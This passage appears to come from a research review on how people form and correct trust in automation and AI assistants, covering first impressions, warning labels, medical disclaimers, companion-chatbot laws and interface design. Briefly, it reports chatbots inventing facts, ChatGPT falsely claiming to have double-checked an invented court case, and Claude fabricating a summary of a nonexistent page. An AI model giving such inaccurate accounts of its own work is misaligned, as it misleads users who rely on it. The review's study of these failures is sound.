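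Beggiato and Krems measured trust, while Barg-Walkow and Rogers asked how reliable the automation was, which may explain why their results seem opposed. In Beggiato and Krems, the flattering introduction caused a lasting loss of trust, and the effect of the unflattering one faded. A driver can learn exactly when cruise control fails and still trust it less because the failures came as a surprise. It is also easier to notice that a predicted problem has not occurred than to work out that automation described as 60% reliable is actually 75% reliable.

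The drivers also had a visual side task, and Beggiato treated slower work on it as a sign that they expected trouble. Correctly informed drivers slowed down on this task when the system was likely to reach its limits. Drivers given the idealised description did so only after they had met each kind of situation once, and on a real road that first encounter could end in a collision.

By the second drive, people were already paying less attention to the problems that had never occurred. They were right to, because the warnings about those problems were false, but people forget true warnings in the same way. In a second study, 15 people read the owner's manual and then drove a real car with cruise control along the same route ten times in two months. Their trust levelled off after the fifth trip, or about three and a half hours of driving, and they tended to forget the system's limits that they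 had not encountered.

Ordinary car owners may learn less than people who studied the manual for an experiment. *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2022) followed 39 people who had recently bought their first car with adaptive cruise control and tested their understanding of the system six times in six months. Understanding improved overall, mainly because owners learned more about what the system could not do. But those who knew little did not improve, and some did worse on the last test than on the first. One subgroup knew little but was highly confident.

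After six months, the owners as a group understood the system better than people given minimal training in an earlier study, but not as well as people given thorough training. The researchers did not vary how the system was introduced, so they cannot say where the owners' mistakes came from. Repeated testing may also have made these owners think harder about cruise control than most people do.

A person's basic theory of how a system works may change most slowly of all. In *How it Works*, Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007) put screens outside the offices of four managers in a university's human resources department. Each screen showed a colour between red and green to indicate whether the manager could be interrupted. The system estimated this from signals such as typing and sound. The researchers interviewed eight of the managers' staff several times over six weeks.

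By the end, the staff had dropped many of their early mistakes about what the system could sense. Their overall theories of how it reached an estimate changed little, even when those theories were wrong and the staff had seen evidence against them. The system's estimates matched what the managers said about themselves more than 90% of the time, so staff with a wrong theory would seldom have interrupted a manager at a bad time and could keep the theory without much trouble, as people do with the valve theory of the thermostat.

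Eight people in one department cannot show how common this is, but a chatbot user could easily do something similar. Someone who believes that a chatbot looks up every answer might learn that it is unreliable about opening hours, decide that its database must be out of date, and still believe that it looks everything up.

### Good and bad starts

An AI assistant's first few answers also create an impression, regardless of the launch announcement. Researchers can study this by showing all participants the same successes and failures but varying the order from person to person.

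*Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which students judged whether kitchen staff in 30 cooking videos were following a list of rules. The students could search the videos with a tool that recognised some foods and actions much better than others. Some students began with rules that the tool handled well, and others with rules that exposed its weaknesses. The researchers analysed results from 110 students.

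Students who saw the tool's strengths first made more mistakes, apparently because they relied on it too much. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated how well it recognised the things it was good at. Half the students also saw explanations of the tool's answers, but these did not remove either effect. A bad first impression helped because the students could watch the videos and judge for themselves. Such an impression would do more harm if the tool were better at the job than its users.

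A bad start affects people only if they notice the early errors. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) showed people 40 pictures of insects, spiders and similar animals, each with a name that supposedly came from an image classifier. Only 19 of the names were right. Some people saw all the right names first, and others all the wrong ones. About half of the 111 people in the analysis had studied entomology at university for at least a year, and the rest knew little about it.

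The entomologists who saw the right names first trusted the system highly at the start, then trusted it less when it started making errors. Those who saw the errors first started with low trust, which rose only slightly. One noticed that the system had become much better but still distrusted it because its early mistakes were "too scandalous." Of the 27 people in this group, eight said their trust had increased a little, and five said it had fallen even though the answers had improved.

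Novices trusted the system whether its errors came early or late, and they overestimated its accuracy. Most could not tell a wrong name from a right one, so early errors did not give them a bad first impression. The same could be true of chatbots. A lawyer may give up on an assistant that invents cases in its first three answers, while a client who asks the same questions may be impressed.

Both of these experiments took place in a single sitting. In *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) studied 201 people over three sessions, two days apart, and found that a bad first impression need not be permanent. In each session, participants searched a housing website for a home that met a list of requirements. They could ask a program for a suggestion and check its details before accepting it. Within each session, the program's suggestions were either all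 correct or all incorrect, and the researchers tested all eight possible sequences of correct and incorrect sessions.

When the program failed in the first session and worked in the next two, people's trust rose after the second session and again after the third. Among people who got good suggestions in two of the three sessions, the position of the bad session made no reliable difference. When only one session was good, order did seem to matter, and people trusted the program more, on average, if the good session came first than if it came last.

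Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that first impressions matter, but this comparison used trust averaged over all three sessions. A good first session could also raise the two later ratings, which a good last session could not do. If people change their minds slowly, the averages would differ in this way even without any special influence from the first session.

Trust probably recovered because people could tell whether the program was working. After opening a suggestion, they submitted it about 62% of the time in sessions where the program was right and 15% of the time in sessions where it was wrong. Recovery would be harder for people who cannot check the answers, like the novices in the insect experiment.

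### Why impressions outlast the evidence

The novices kept a false impression because they had no usable feedback. Four other mechanisms could preserve an impression even when feedback is available:

- Anchoring means giving the starting belief too much weight and new evidence too little.
- Confirmation means accepting evidence that fits the impression and explaining away evidence that does not.
- Selective testing means giving the system only the kinds of task it is already expected to do well.
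- Avoidance means hardly using the system, and so seeing little evidence of any kind.

Researchers can isolate anchoring only if participants see every success and failure. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated assistant to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures. Each task had ten items, and the assistant was right on 30% of the grammar items, 60% of the trip-planning items and 90% of the picture questions. After every item, people saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to get the next one right.

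Before each task, participants also said how far a single right or wrong answer would change their estimate. The researchers used this to work out how many answers each person's starting belief was worth, like the 20 in the example, and then how far each estimate should move. On average, people moved their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. Anchoring would produce this shortfall, and missing feedback cannot explain it.

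Impressions also carried over from one task to the next. People who rated the assistant ten points higher at the end of one task rated it about three points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat this as an error, because a rational user would start afresh with each unrelated task. That seems a little strict, since someone who knows nothing about an assistant's planning could reasonably treat its grammar as a weak clue to it. In this experiment the clue was misleading, because the assistant was worst at grammar and best at pictures.

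The average also combined two very different responses. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the same data and found that people left their estimate unchanged after 67.3% of the items. When they did change it, they moved it about as far as they should have, according to the calculation. They were more likely to change their estimate when the feedback differed more from what they expected.

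Someone can learn from an answer and still give the same estimate. In the example with Marlow, one right answer would raise an estimate of 60% to only 61.9%, and a person who thinks in round numbers would still say 60%. Some people never changed their estimate during a task, though not because it was already right. Those who never changed it in any of the three tasks were about 30 points off on average at the end, compared with 21 points for everyone else. But the data cannot show how many of them were stubborn, were rounding, or had tired of the question.

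Confirmation bias is harder to isolate. An anchored person gives too little weight to all new evidence, while someone with confirmation bias discounts only evidence that contradicts their impression. The five entomologists whose trust fell as the answers improved may have been looking for further mistakes, or they may have been describing their overall opinion. Tullio and colleagues discuss a related idea called "cognitive lockup", in which experienced users fit each surprise into their existing theory instead of rethinking it. Barg-Walkow and Rogers found that low expectations lasted and high ones did not. Neither bias can fully explain this difference, because both should have preserved the high expectations too.

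Selective testing cannot explain most of these results, because the researchers chose the tasks. It probably matters more in daily life. The Siri users who, after a few failures, asked only for alarms and reminders could not find out whether Siri had improved at other tasks. Selective testing can also keep trust too high. Someone who asks a chatbot only about well-known facts may conclude that it is always right, and then trust its answer about an obscure drug interaction.

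The housing experiment gives the best evidence of avoidance. Among people who received only wrong suggestions, the share who asked for one fell from 54% in the first search to 29% in the last. Avoiding a useless program was sensible, but it would have made them slow to notice if the program improved. Another 26 of the 201 participants never asked for a suggestion, and the researchers left them out of the analysis of trust. If some of them stayed away because they distrusted the program, the published results underestimate how long distrust can last.

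Someone who avoids an assistant can keep a bad impression of it even if they learn perfectly from each answer they see. Suppose the person who heard that Marlow was 60% reliable uses it a tenth as often as the other person. By the time the other person has seen 180 answers and reached an estimate of 76.5%, the person who heard 60% has seen 18 and is still at about 67%. But avoidance probably doesn't explain the lasting low expectations that Barg-Walkow and Rogers found, because the people with those expectations used the automation about as much as everyone else.

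### When the system changes

In most of these studies, the system stayed the same while people slowly learned about it. But chatbots change while people are still learning about them, so even an accurate impression can become outdated. Someone who discovered in 2023 that chatbots invent facts, and still rejects most of what a chatbot tells them about history or tax, may now be rejecting many correct answers.

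More experience with an assistant can make an outdated impression of it harder to correct. Suppose someone checked 100 of Marlow's answers in 2023 and found 70 of them right, and now uses a version that is right 95% of the time. If they give old and new answers equal weight, they will estimate its accuracy at only 82.5% after checking 100 new answers, and they would need to check 1,150 to reach 93%. Someone who realised that Marlow was in effect a new product could ignore the old answers and reach an accurate estimate much sooner. A new version number might prompt people to do this, but companies release new versions so often that many users may take no notice.

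The evidence that people are making this mistake is only indirect. Biswas and colleagues suggest that a user who sees a chatbot invent one fact may go on doubting it after many correct answers. Slow updating makes that plausible, but they did not test it, because their assistant's accuracy on each task never changed. Participants in *To Err Is AI!* (2024) tended to underestimate the AI's performance while being optimistic about how well they would do working with it. The researchers think this can contribute to under-reliance, and advise against leaving users with a bad first impression when showing them an AI's weaknesses.

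Surveys cannot settle the question either. The programmers who told Stack Overflow in 2025 that they distrusted AI tools may have been remembering older, worse ones, or they may equally have been giving the new tools harder work and finding new mistakes. A better study would randomly assign people to start with an old model or a current one, then move everyone to the current model. If the people who started with the old model kept rejecting more right answers than the others for weeks, their outdated first impression would be the likely cause.

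The housing program that failed at first and then worked is the closest parallel among these experiments to a chatbot that has improved. It gives some reason for optimism, because trust recovered within days. But the researchers paid people to return, and each suggestion was easy to check. Someone who gave up on chatbots in 2023 isn't paid to go back. If they do return, they may test the chatbot on the kind of question it once got wrong, which would be a good way to find out whether it has improved. Or they may try one easy question that the old version would also have got right, and learn almost nothing from the correct answer.

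The 2023 lesson that chatbots make things up is still partly true, and OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra has a chapter on invented facts. A person's sense of how often this happens, and on which subjects, is the part most likely to be out of date.

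## Do warnings and reminders correct a misleading introduction?

Experience corrects a first impression only if people keep using an assistant and notice its mistakes. A notice on the screen can reach them on the first day, before they have seen a single error. Companies and lawmakers use three kinds:

- A standing label stays on the screen whatever the assistant writes, like the line under ChatGPT's chat box: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."
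- A caution appears inside or beside an answer, such as "I am not a doctor" at the end of a reply about chest pain.
- A machine reminder tells people that they are talking to software and not to a person.

Labels and cautions are about errors, so they could offset an introduction that presents the assistant as an expert. Reminders that the assistant is a machine contain no information about its accuracy and are mainly a response to introductions that present it as a companion.

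### The label under the chat box

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's own warning label on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three short cases and chose between two diagnoses. They then saw advice attributed to ChatGPT that always argued for the other diagnosis, after which they could change their answer. Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the label and 15.9% with it.

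This result may not apply everywhere, because these students already gave the advice so little weight that a warning could not reduce their reliance much further. On a scale from 0 (ignoring advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), they averaged 0.15, compared with about 0.30 in earlier research on advice. Many had presumably also seen the same sentence in ChatGPT, so even the group without the label may have remembered it.

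The estimate is also imprecise. The label multiplied the odds of a change by 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 2.59. From a starting rate of 15.3%, that interval is consistent with the label cutting changes to about 8% or raising them to about 32%. Because the researchers wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, a student who switched was not necessarily making a mistake, so the trial could not show whether the label helps people reject wrong advice.

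Testing whether a warning works requires advice that is clearly right or wrong. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. For some, every piece of advice ended with the same sentence asking them to verify it. Others saw advice with its uncertain words highlighted, or advice that hinted at the answer without stating it.

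| Advice on the logic questions | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 66% | 56% |
| Sentence asking people to verify | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer hinted at | 58% | 37% |

These figures exclude cases in which a person's first answer already matched the advice. Highlighting and hints made people reject more wrong advice. People who saw them also accepted less right advice, though that difference could be due to chance. Only the plain sentence reliably improved the balance between accepting right and wrong advice. People who saw it accepted right advice 1.62 times as often as wrong advice, compared with 1.17 times for people who saw no notice. They also gained less confidence from accepting wrong advice than right advice.

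This result is encouraging but fragile. The sentence did not detectably improve the balance on the jars, where it mostly made people move less towards the advice. Bo and colleagues compared this balance 12 times across both tasks, counting three different definitions of reliance for the jars. Only one comparison passed the usual test for a reliable difference, which could easily be chance. The sentence also did not reliably make people's final answers to the logic questions more accurate.

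Each participant also saw the sentence only four times. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that keeps appearing for no good reason, and suggest that disclaimers may work best for new or occasional users. They cite another positive result, from a classroom study in which a persistent disclaimer reduced students' over-reliance on a chatbot's wrong guidance.

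Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies relevant to the chatbots that companies, hospitals and other organisations offer to the public. They concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they examined. In one misinformation study they describe, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's trust in AI generally but did not stop particular false claims from influencing them.

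The review is slightly more critical of disclaimers than its evidence supports. It presents Bo's experiment as a sign that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour, but Bo and colleagues measured behaviour and confidence, not awareness, and the disclaimer was the most successful intervention they tested. It is fair to call the trial results so far "weak and mixed", but too strong to say that disclaimers "fail".

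### Cautions about particular answers

A label that is always displayed appears with both right and wrong answers, so it can't help people tell which are which. It can only make people more careful in general.

Suppose Marlow gives a user 100 answers. Ten are legal citations, and five of those are invented. The other 90 answers contain five more errors. The user has time to check ten answers. If a general label prompts them to check ten at random, they will find one error on average. If Marlow's makers put a caution beside each citation and the user checks those instead, they will find five.

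Programmer and blogger Simon Willison made a similar argument in *ChatGPT should include inline tips* (2023), soon after a lawyer submitted ChatGPT's invented cases to a court. The label on every page of ChatGPT then warned that it "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." Willison called this a massive understatement. The label would lead readers to expect an occasional error, but ChatGPT had also claimed to have double-checked an invented case and found it in legal databases that it could not search.

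Willison proposed showing cautions only when they were relevant. For example, a user who asked for court cases would see a warning that ChatGPT was very likely to invent some. Willison wanted these cautions to look different from the answer and avoid the word "I", so that users would not mistake them for the chatbot's own remarks. Two months later, Anthropic's Claude was showing something similar. When Willison asked it to summarise a web page that did not exist, he saw a notice warning users that Claude could not visit links and might invent things, but Claude still invented a summary.

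Specific cautions need more updating than general ones. Willison thought ChatGPT might need hundreds of specific cautions, and one of the examples, that the model had no internet access, would now be wrong for many chatbots. An outdated caution could cause under-reliance, just as an outdated first impression can.

The evidence for targeted warnings is promising but thin. Blanchard and colleagues describe one study in which telling people where an AI tended to fail helped them find errors in three kinds of task. But none of the studies they reviewed compared a risky subject with a safer one in the same experiment, so we do not know how well people would focus their checking if a chatbot marked some subjects as risky.

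### When the warning and the tone disagree

None of these trials gave people a misleading introduction before the warning. The Cadillac experiment came closer. Both groups of drivers received the same accurate warnings, but the name, pictures and tone around the warnings still influenced them.

In an online experiment with 594 people, Metzger and colleagues tested how a warning and a chatbot's tone affect trust (*Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents*, 2024). Telling participants beforehand that the chatbot might be inaccurate did not affect their trust, but an authoritative writing style raised it. If this holds for real products, training an assistant to sound certain may raise users' trust more than a warning label lowers it.

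*Always Check Important Information!* (Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle, 2025) reports three experiments on scientific texts attributed to AI, in which tone also mattered more than the disclaimer. The type of disclaimer had no effect on how people judged the text. In the first experiment, people found a text less credible when it gave opinions instead of presenting information neutrally, but whether they had read about AI's strengths or its limitations made no difference. However, people only judged the texts and did not have to act on them.

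A company could instead demonstrate a weakness before people start using its AI. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, introduced 418 people in the UK to a program that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Some learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the program's prediction. Others saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both, and some saw no examples. Everyone then rated 15 predictions.

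People who had seen this weakness rated individual predictions differently from people who had seen no examples, though not on every measure of calibration. Their overall trust in the program did not differ reliably after the researchers controlled for factors including how readily people trust AI in general. There was no detectable difference between the effects of confident and unconfident examples.

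Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction, but that conclusion partly reflects how they measured calibration. They compared each person's ratings with the program's performance on the 15 cases that person saw. Someone who rates every prediction at 70 out of 100 will therefore look perfectly calibrated if the program gets 70% of their cases right and ten points off if it gets 80% right, even if they have noticed nothing about its accuracy. In the trust ratings themselves, the set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction added 5.4%, so the two mattered about equally.

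Participants did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases either. They had little chance to, because the researchers never told them which predictions were correct.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

Chatbot answers used to include more cautions. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often models' answers included a disclaimer that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. Between February and April 2025, they put 500 medical questions to models from several years, asking each question three times. The share of answers with this disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models from 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

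The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Even then, the model added a disclaimer to only 0.3% of its answers about drug safety and interactions, compared with 80.7% of its answers about mental health.

Sharma and colleagues also showed models mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. They report that the share of these answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the second figure looks too low. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 2025 model, added a disclaimer to 68.8% of its answers about X-rays and to more than a quarter of its answers about the other images. The published rates for the four 2025 models average about 10%, which is still a large fall from 2023.

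The count may also overstate how much useful caution disappeared. The researchers did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so a reply that sent someone with chest pain straight to hospital could be recorded as having none. They also tested the models through the developer interface, where ChatGPT's standing label does not appear. The count ended before the release of GPT-5, so it does not show whether cautions have declined further or returned in newer models.

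Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies human-AI interaction at MIT, suggested a commercial motive for dropping disclaimers in O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*. Without them, Pataranutaporn said, people worry less about false advice and use the chatbots more. Companies may also have decided that better models needed fewer warnings. Among the models that Sharma and colleagues tested on images, the more accurate ones tended to include fewer disclaimers. But accuracy rose and disclaimers fell over the same years, so the rise in accuracy may not have caused the drop in disclaimers.

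It is hard to tell how much harm the change did. The trials of general warnings give little reason to think that "I am not a doctor" prevented much over-reliance, but they involved medical students, logic puzzles and jars of beans. A frightened patient asking about their own symptoms might respond differently.

### Acting on the claim itself

A company that posts a disclaimer usually also advertises the product. Blanchard and colleagues argue that advertising can suppress the doubt a disclaimer is meant to raise, because people who read that a tool is reliable may assume someone has already checked its answers.

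Regulators can act against misleading advertising, as California did over Tesla's use of "Autopilot". In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, launched Operation AI Comply against companies it accused of making deceptive claims about AI. One of them, DoNotPay, had marketed its chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer without evidence. The commission's final order, in January 2025, included a $193,000 penalty. DoNotPay's expert framing was explicit, and vaguer promises of intelligence or good judgement may be harder to disprove.

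Companies can also be liable for what a chatbot tells a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. By the same reasoning, a general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes may not protect a company much.

### Reminders that a companion is a machine

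New York and California both require companion chatbots to remind users that they are talking to a machine. The New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) covers all users, while the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) is aimed mainly at minors and people who might mistake the chatbot for a human. *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the dates the laws took effect, and *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, from the law firm Manatt, describes the New York penalties.

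| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 5 November 2025 | January 2026 |
| Adults | A notice when a conversation starts, at most once a day, and at least every three hours if it continues | A notice if a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human |
| Minors | Same as adults | If the company knows the user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI and, at least every three hours, remind them of this and suggest a break |
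| Enforcement | The state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

An earlier version of California's bill was broader, requiring reminders for all users at the start of every conversation and every three hours after that, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

The reminders are meant to interrupt long sessions as well as to inform people. *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, the governor's announcement as republished by Flack Broadcasting, lists them under the heading "Interrupt extended use". An adult who knows that a companion is software could still benefit from an interruption after three hours.

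Supporters can also argue that people may know a fact but stop keeping it in mind. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people came to see the warmer versions of the AI as relatively more like a friend than a tool, though nobody had hidden that it was an AI. A single notice on the first day might not counteract a gradual change like this. Children may also be less certain than adults about what they are talking to.

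Critics object that most people who use companion apps already know the chatbot isn't human, so a reminder teaches them nothing and may hurt them. Someone who turns to a chatbot because they have nobody else may feel lonelier when reminded that it isn't a person. The reminder could also arrive while they are describing a crisis, and they might stop confiding in the chatbot without finding anyone better to talk to. This is plausible, but a person who spends hours a day with a chatbot may also have the most to gain from a break.

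Ratings of simulated conversations offer some indirect evidence. Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026), in *COMPANIONSIM*, used a language model to write 2,240 conversations between a user and a chatbot. In some, the chatbot mentioned that it was an AI, while in others it did things such as calling the user "my darling" or dismissing their feelings. They then asked 628 Americans, and later 3,646 people in the US, the UK, India and Nigeria, to rate the chatbots.

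In both studies, people liked the chatbot less when it mentioned being an AI, but their liking fell less than half as much as when it dismissed the user's feelings. In the larger study, mentioning it was an AI also made the chatbot seem less human and lowered emotional trust, meaning people's willingness to be open with it. The American participants in the smaller study also trusted its competence less, but the larger study found no reliable effect on trust in competence.

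These results fit part of the critics' argument, since a chatbot that seems colder may comfort people less. They also suggest that reminders can weaken the impression that a companion introduction creates. But the raters were reading other people's invented conversations, and nobody was relying on the chatbot for company. The reminder also came from the chatbot during the conversation, whereas the laws allow a separate notice from the company. The ratings therefore cannot show whether a legally required reminder makes a lonely user feel worse.

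Reminders that an assistant is a machine seem unlikely to do much to stop people from accepting its wrong answers. In the experiments on human-like chatbots, people's beliefs about an AI's feelings were only weakly related to whether they accepted its answers, so someone who understands that Marlow is a machine may still believe a wrong answer it gives about a loan.

Reminders every three hours may also miss many of the people the laws aim to protect. Participants in Kirk's trial grew sadder about saying goodbye to the warmer versions even though each conversation lasted only minutes. They would have seen a notice at the start of each day's conversation under New York's law, but an adult who already knew the chatbot was an AI might never have seen one under California's.

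## Do teaching and interface design work better than warnings?

A permanent warning label looks the same beside every answer, so it doesn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. A short lesson could teach people which answers to doubt, and an interface could show evidence for each answer. Both can also make people suspicious of every answer. A measure improves calibration only if it reduces over-reliance or under-reliance by more than it increases the other.

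Researchers have rarely compared teaching or interface design with a warning. Bo and colleagues did, and found that a plain sentence asking people to verify the advice worked slightly better than highlighting and hints. Most other experiments compare a lesson or design with no intervention or with another version of the same lesson or design.

### Lessons before use

*Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?* (Ayre, Taba and colleagues, 2025) tested a lesson with Australian adults who had used ChatGPT but had no university education. The study randomly assigned them to watch a 3-minute-40-second animation, look through seven images with the same content, or read an unrelated poster about healthy eating. The lesson presented general questions, such as what gout is, as fairly safe, and questions about a person's own treatment,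 test results or symptoms as risky. The analysis covered 592 people.

| Average rating out of 5 | Animation | Images | No lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to ask lower-risk questions | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Intention to ask higher-risk questions | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| Trust in ChatGPT | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |

People who saw the lesson were less willing to ask the risky questions but just as willing to ask the safer ones. This is close to what Lee and See mean by specificity. General trust was also lower, so if the study had used only a trust questionnaire, the lesson would have seemed to put people off the assistant in general.

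However, Ayre and colleagues measured intentions a few minutes after the lesson, and people may have been repeating what they had just learned. The animation may also have worked better than the images partly because participants had to stay on its page nearly four times as long. Nobody in the trial asked ChatGPT anything, so the trial did not measure over-reliance or under-reliance. If ChatGPT now interprets blood tests well, a lesson written in 2024 could lead people to reject useful answers. People who stop asking ChatGPT whether a symptom needs a doctor are better off only if they ask somebody else.

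A product can also prepare people for its mistakes when they first open it. In 2019, Rafal Kocielnik, Saleema Amershi and Paul Bennett tested three ways of doing this with an assistant that looked for meeting requests in emails and was right only half the time: an accuracy indicator, an explanation with examples, and a control for adjusting the assistant's behaviour. Preparing people this way made them more willing to accept the assistant.

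Acceptance is a different goal from calibration, since people could be content with an assistant and still miss its errors. The same researchers found that people judged two equally accurate versions very differently when one mostly missed meeting requests and the other mostly raised false alarms. Users therefore care about the type of error, which an accuracy figure leaves out.

### Trained doctors and planted errors

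People can still be misled by wrong advice after much longer training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

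Doctors who received AI suggestions containing errors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Every doctor had taken the training, so the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

Part of the 14-point gap also reflects a lack of useful advice rather than over-reliance. The comparison group received error-free suggestions from ChatGPT on all six cases, whereas a doctor who spotted every planted error would still have had to solve three cases without useful advice. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a Saudi university's announcement of a talk on this research, mistakenly describes the gap as a drop relative to unassisted doctors.

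A related trial gives a rough estimate of how much that help improved diagnosis. KAUST credits AI training with a gain of 27.5 percentage points in diagnostic accuracy. But *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), which appears to be the same trial's registration, describes a plan to train all the doctors and vary only whether they could use ChatGPT. The 27.5 points would then measure how much ChatGPT helped trained doctors.

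In the trial with planted errors, a 14-point gap over six cases would be a 28-point gap on the three altered cases, if the errors did not affect scores on the other three. Doctors in the related trial gained almost exactly that much from ChatGPT. Trained doctors may therefore have done about as well with a wrong suggestion as they would have with none. This is only a guess, because the two trials may have used different cases, but it makes the result weaker evidence of over-reliance than the researchers took it to be.

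Students have trouble telling when AI has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 of them and got worse for 26. Both groups reported being more influenced by AI than students whose accuracy did not change, so feeling influenced was not a useful sign that AI had misled them.

### Who takes the lesson?

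Outside a trial, people can ignore a lesson. *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (Greatbatch, Young and colleagues, 2025) reports that most drivers get no formal instruction in driving automation and do not look for any. They learn mainly by trial and error, and in the AAA Foundation's study, this still left new owners with gaps in their understanding after six months.

To find out which lessons drivers would choose to use, the researchers told 61 people that they wanted opinions on an electric car. Each person then went on a 107-mile drive in a Ford with Level 2 automation. About half the drivers could listen to six short messages during the drive, and the rest could watch a video while parked. Everyone also found a three-page booklet on the passenger seat.

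In the first group, 87% said they had used the messages, and 63% of the second group said they had watched the video. Only 56% of all the drivers said they had looked at the booklet. But the car announced the messages aloud, while the invitation to watch the video appeared silently on a screen, so the sound may explain some of the difference. The researchers had also mentioned the materials and asked everyone to use the automation, and few car owners will get such prompting.

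Drivers who got the spoken messages used the automation for 74% of the outward trip, compared with 55% for those who got the video. On the return trip, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance. A lesson can apparently increase reliance as well as caution, but Greatbatch and colleagues did not test whether either lesson helped people drive safely.

That omission is serious because people may know a system's limits and still use it badly. *Effects of Training Content and Approach* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025) reports two experiments with 60 drivers each. The experiments compared lessons with feedback to lessons without it, videos to sessions in a car, and demonstrations to practice. Drivers generally knew more after every kind of lesson, but in a simulator, no kind led to reliably better decisions about switching the automation off when it would not work properly. Each group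 had only about 15 to 20 people, so the experiments could have missed modest differences. They also cannot show how untrained drivers would have done, because all the drivers had some training.

### Sources and explanations

An interface can help people while they are making a decision, so they don't have to remember a lesson. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 American adults eight difficult two-choice questions. Theta, the fictional assistant that Chen and colleagues later used, also answered the questions and was again wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

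| Theta's reply | Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 33% | 78% |
| With an explanation | 22% | 83% |
| With sources | 27% | 68% |
| With both | 20% | 77% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made people agree less with its wrong answers. People also rejected fewer of its right answers when they saw sources, though that difference could be chance. Still, sources clearly affected agreement with right and wrong answers differently, as a measure meant to calibrate reliance should.

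The best design depends on how accurate the assistant is. In this experiment, people got 53% of the questions right with sources alone, 48% with explanations alone, 51% with both and 45% with neither. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted its answers at the same rates, they would have scored 69% with sources alone, 72% with explanations alone and 74% with both. As assistants improve, rejecting right answers becomes a bigger source of error than accepting wrong ones, and explanations that make people more likely to agree with the assistant do less harm.

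Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source and 45 opened at least one every time they could. Yazan and colleagues saw a similar split in their fact-checking experiment. When Theta was wrong and offered sources, participants chose the right answer 37% of the time if they opened one and 24% if they did not. Those who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with, and they spent about twice as long on each question (2.1 minutes versus 1.1).

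Sources may also work less well in real products. Kim and colleagues used links from a search engine and found that all of them were real and relevant, but chatbots sometimes cite pages that do not support their claims or do not exist. Some participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, and invented links could give them the same impression.

People also noticed some contradictions, accepting 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it did not. Kim and colleagues suggest that interfaces could highlight contradictions. Teaching may also help, since Chen and colleagues' video on how language models produce text made viewers warier of answers with contradictory explanations.

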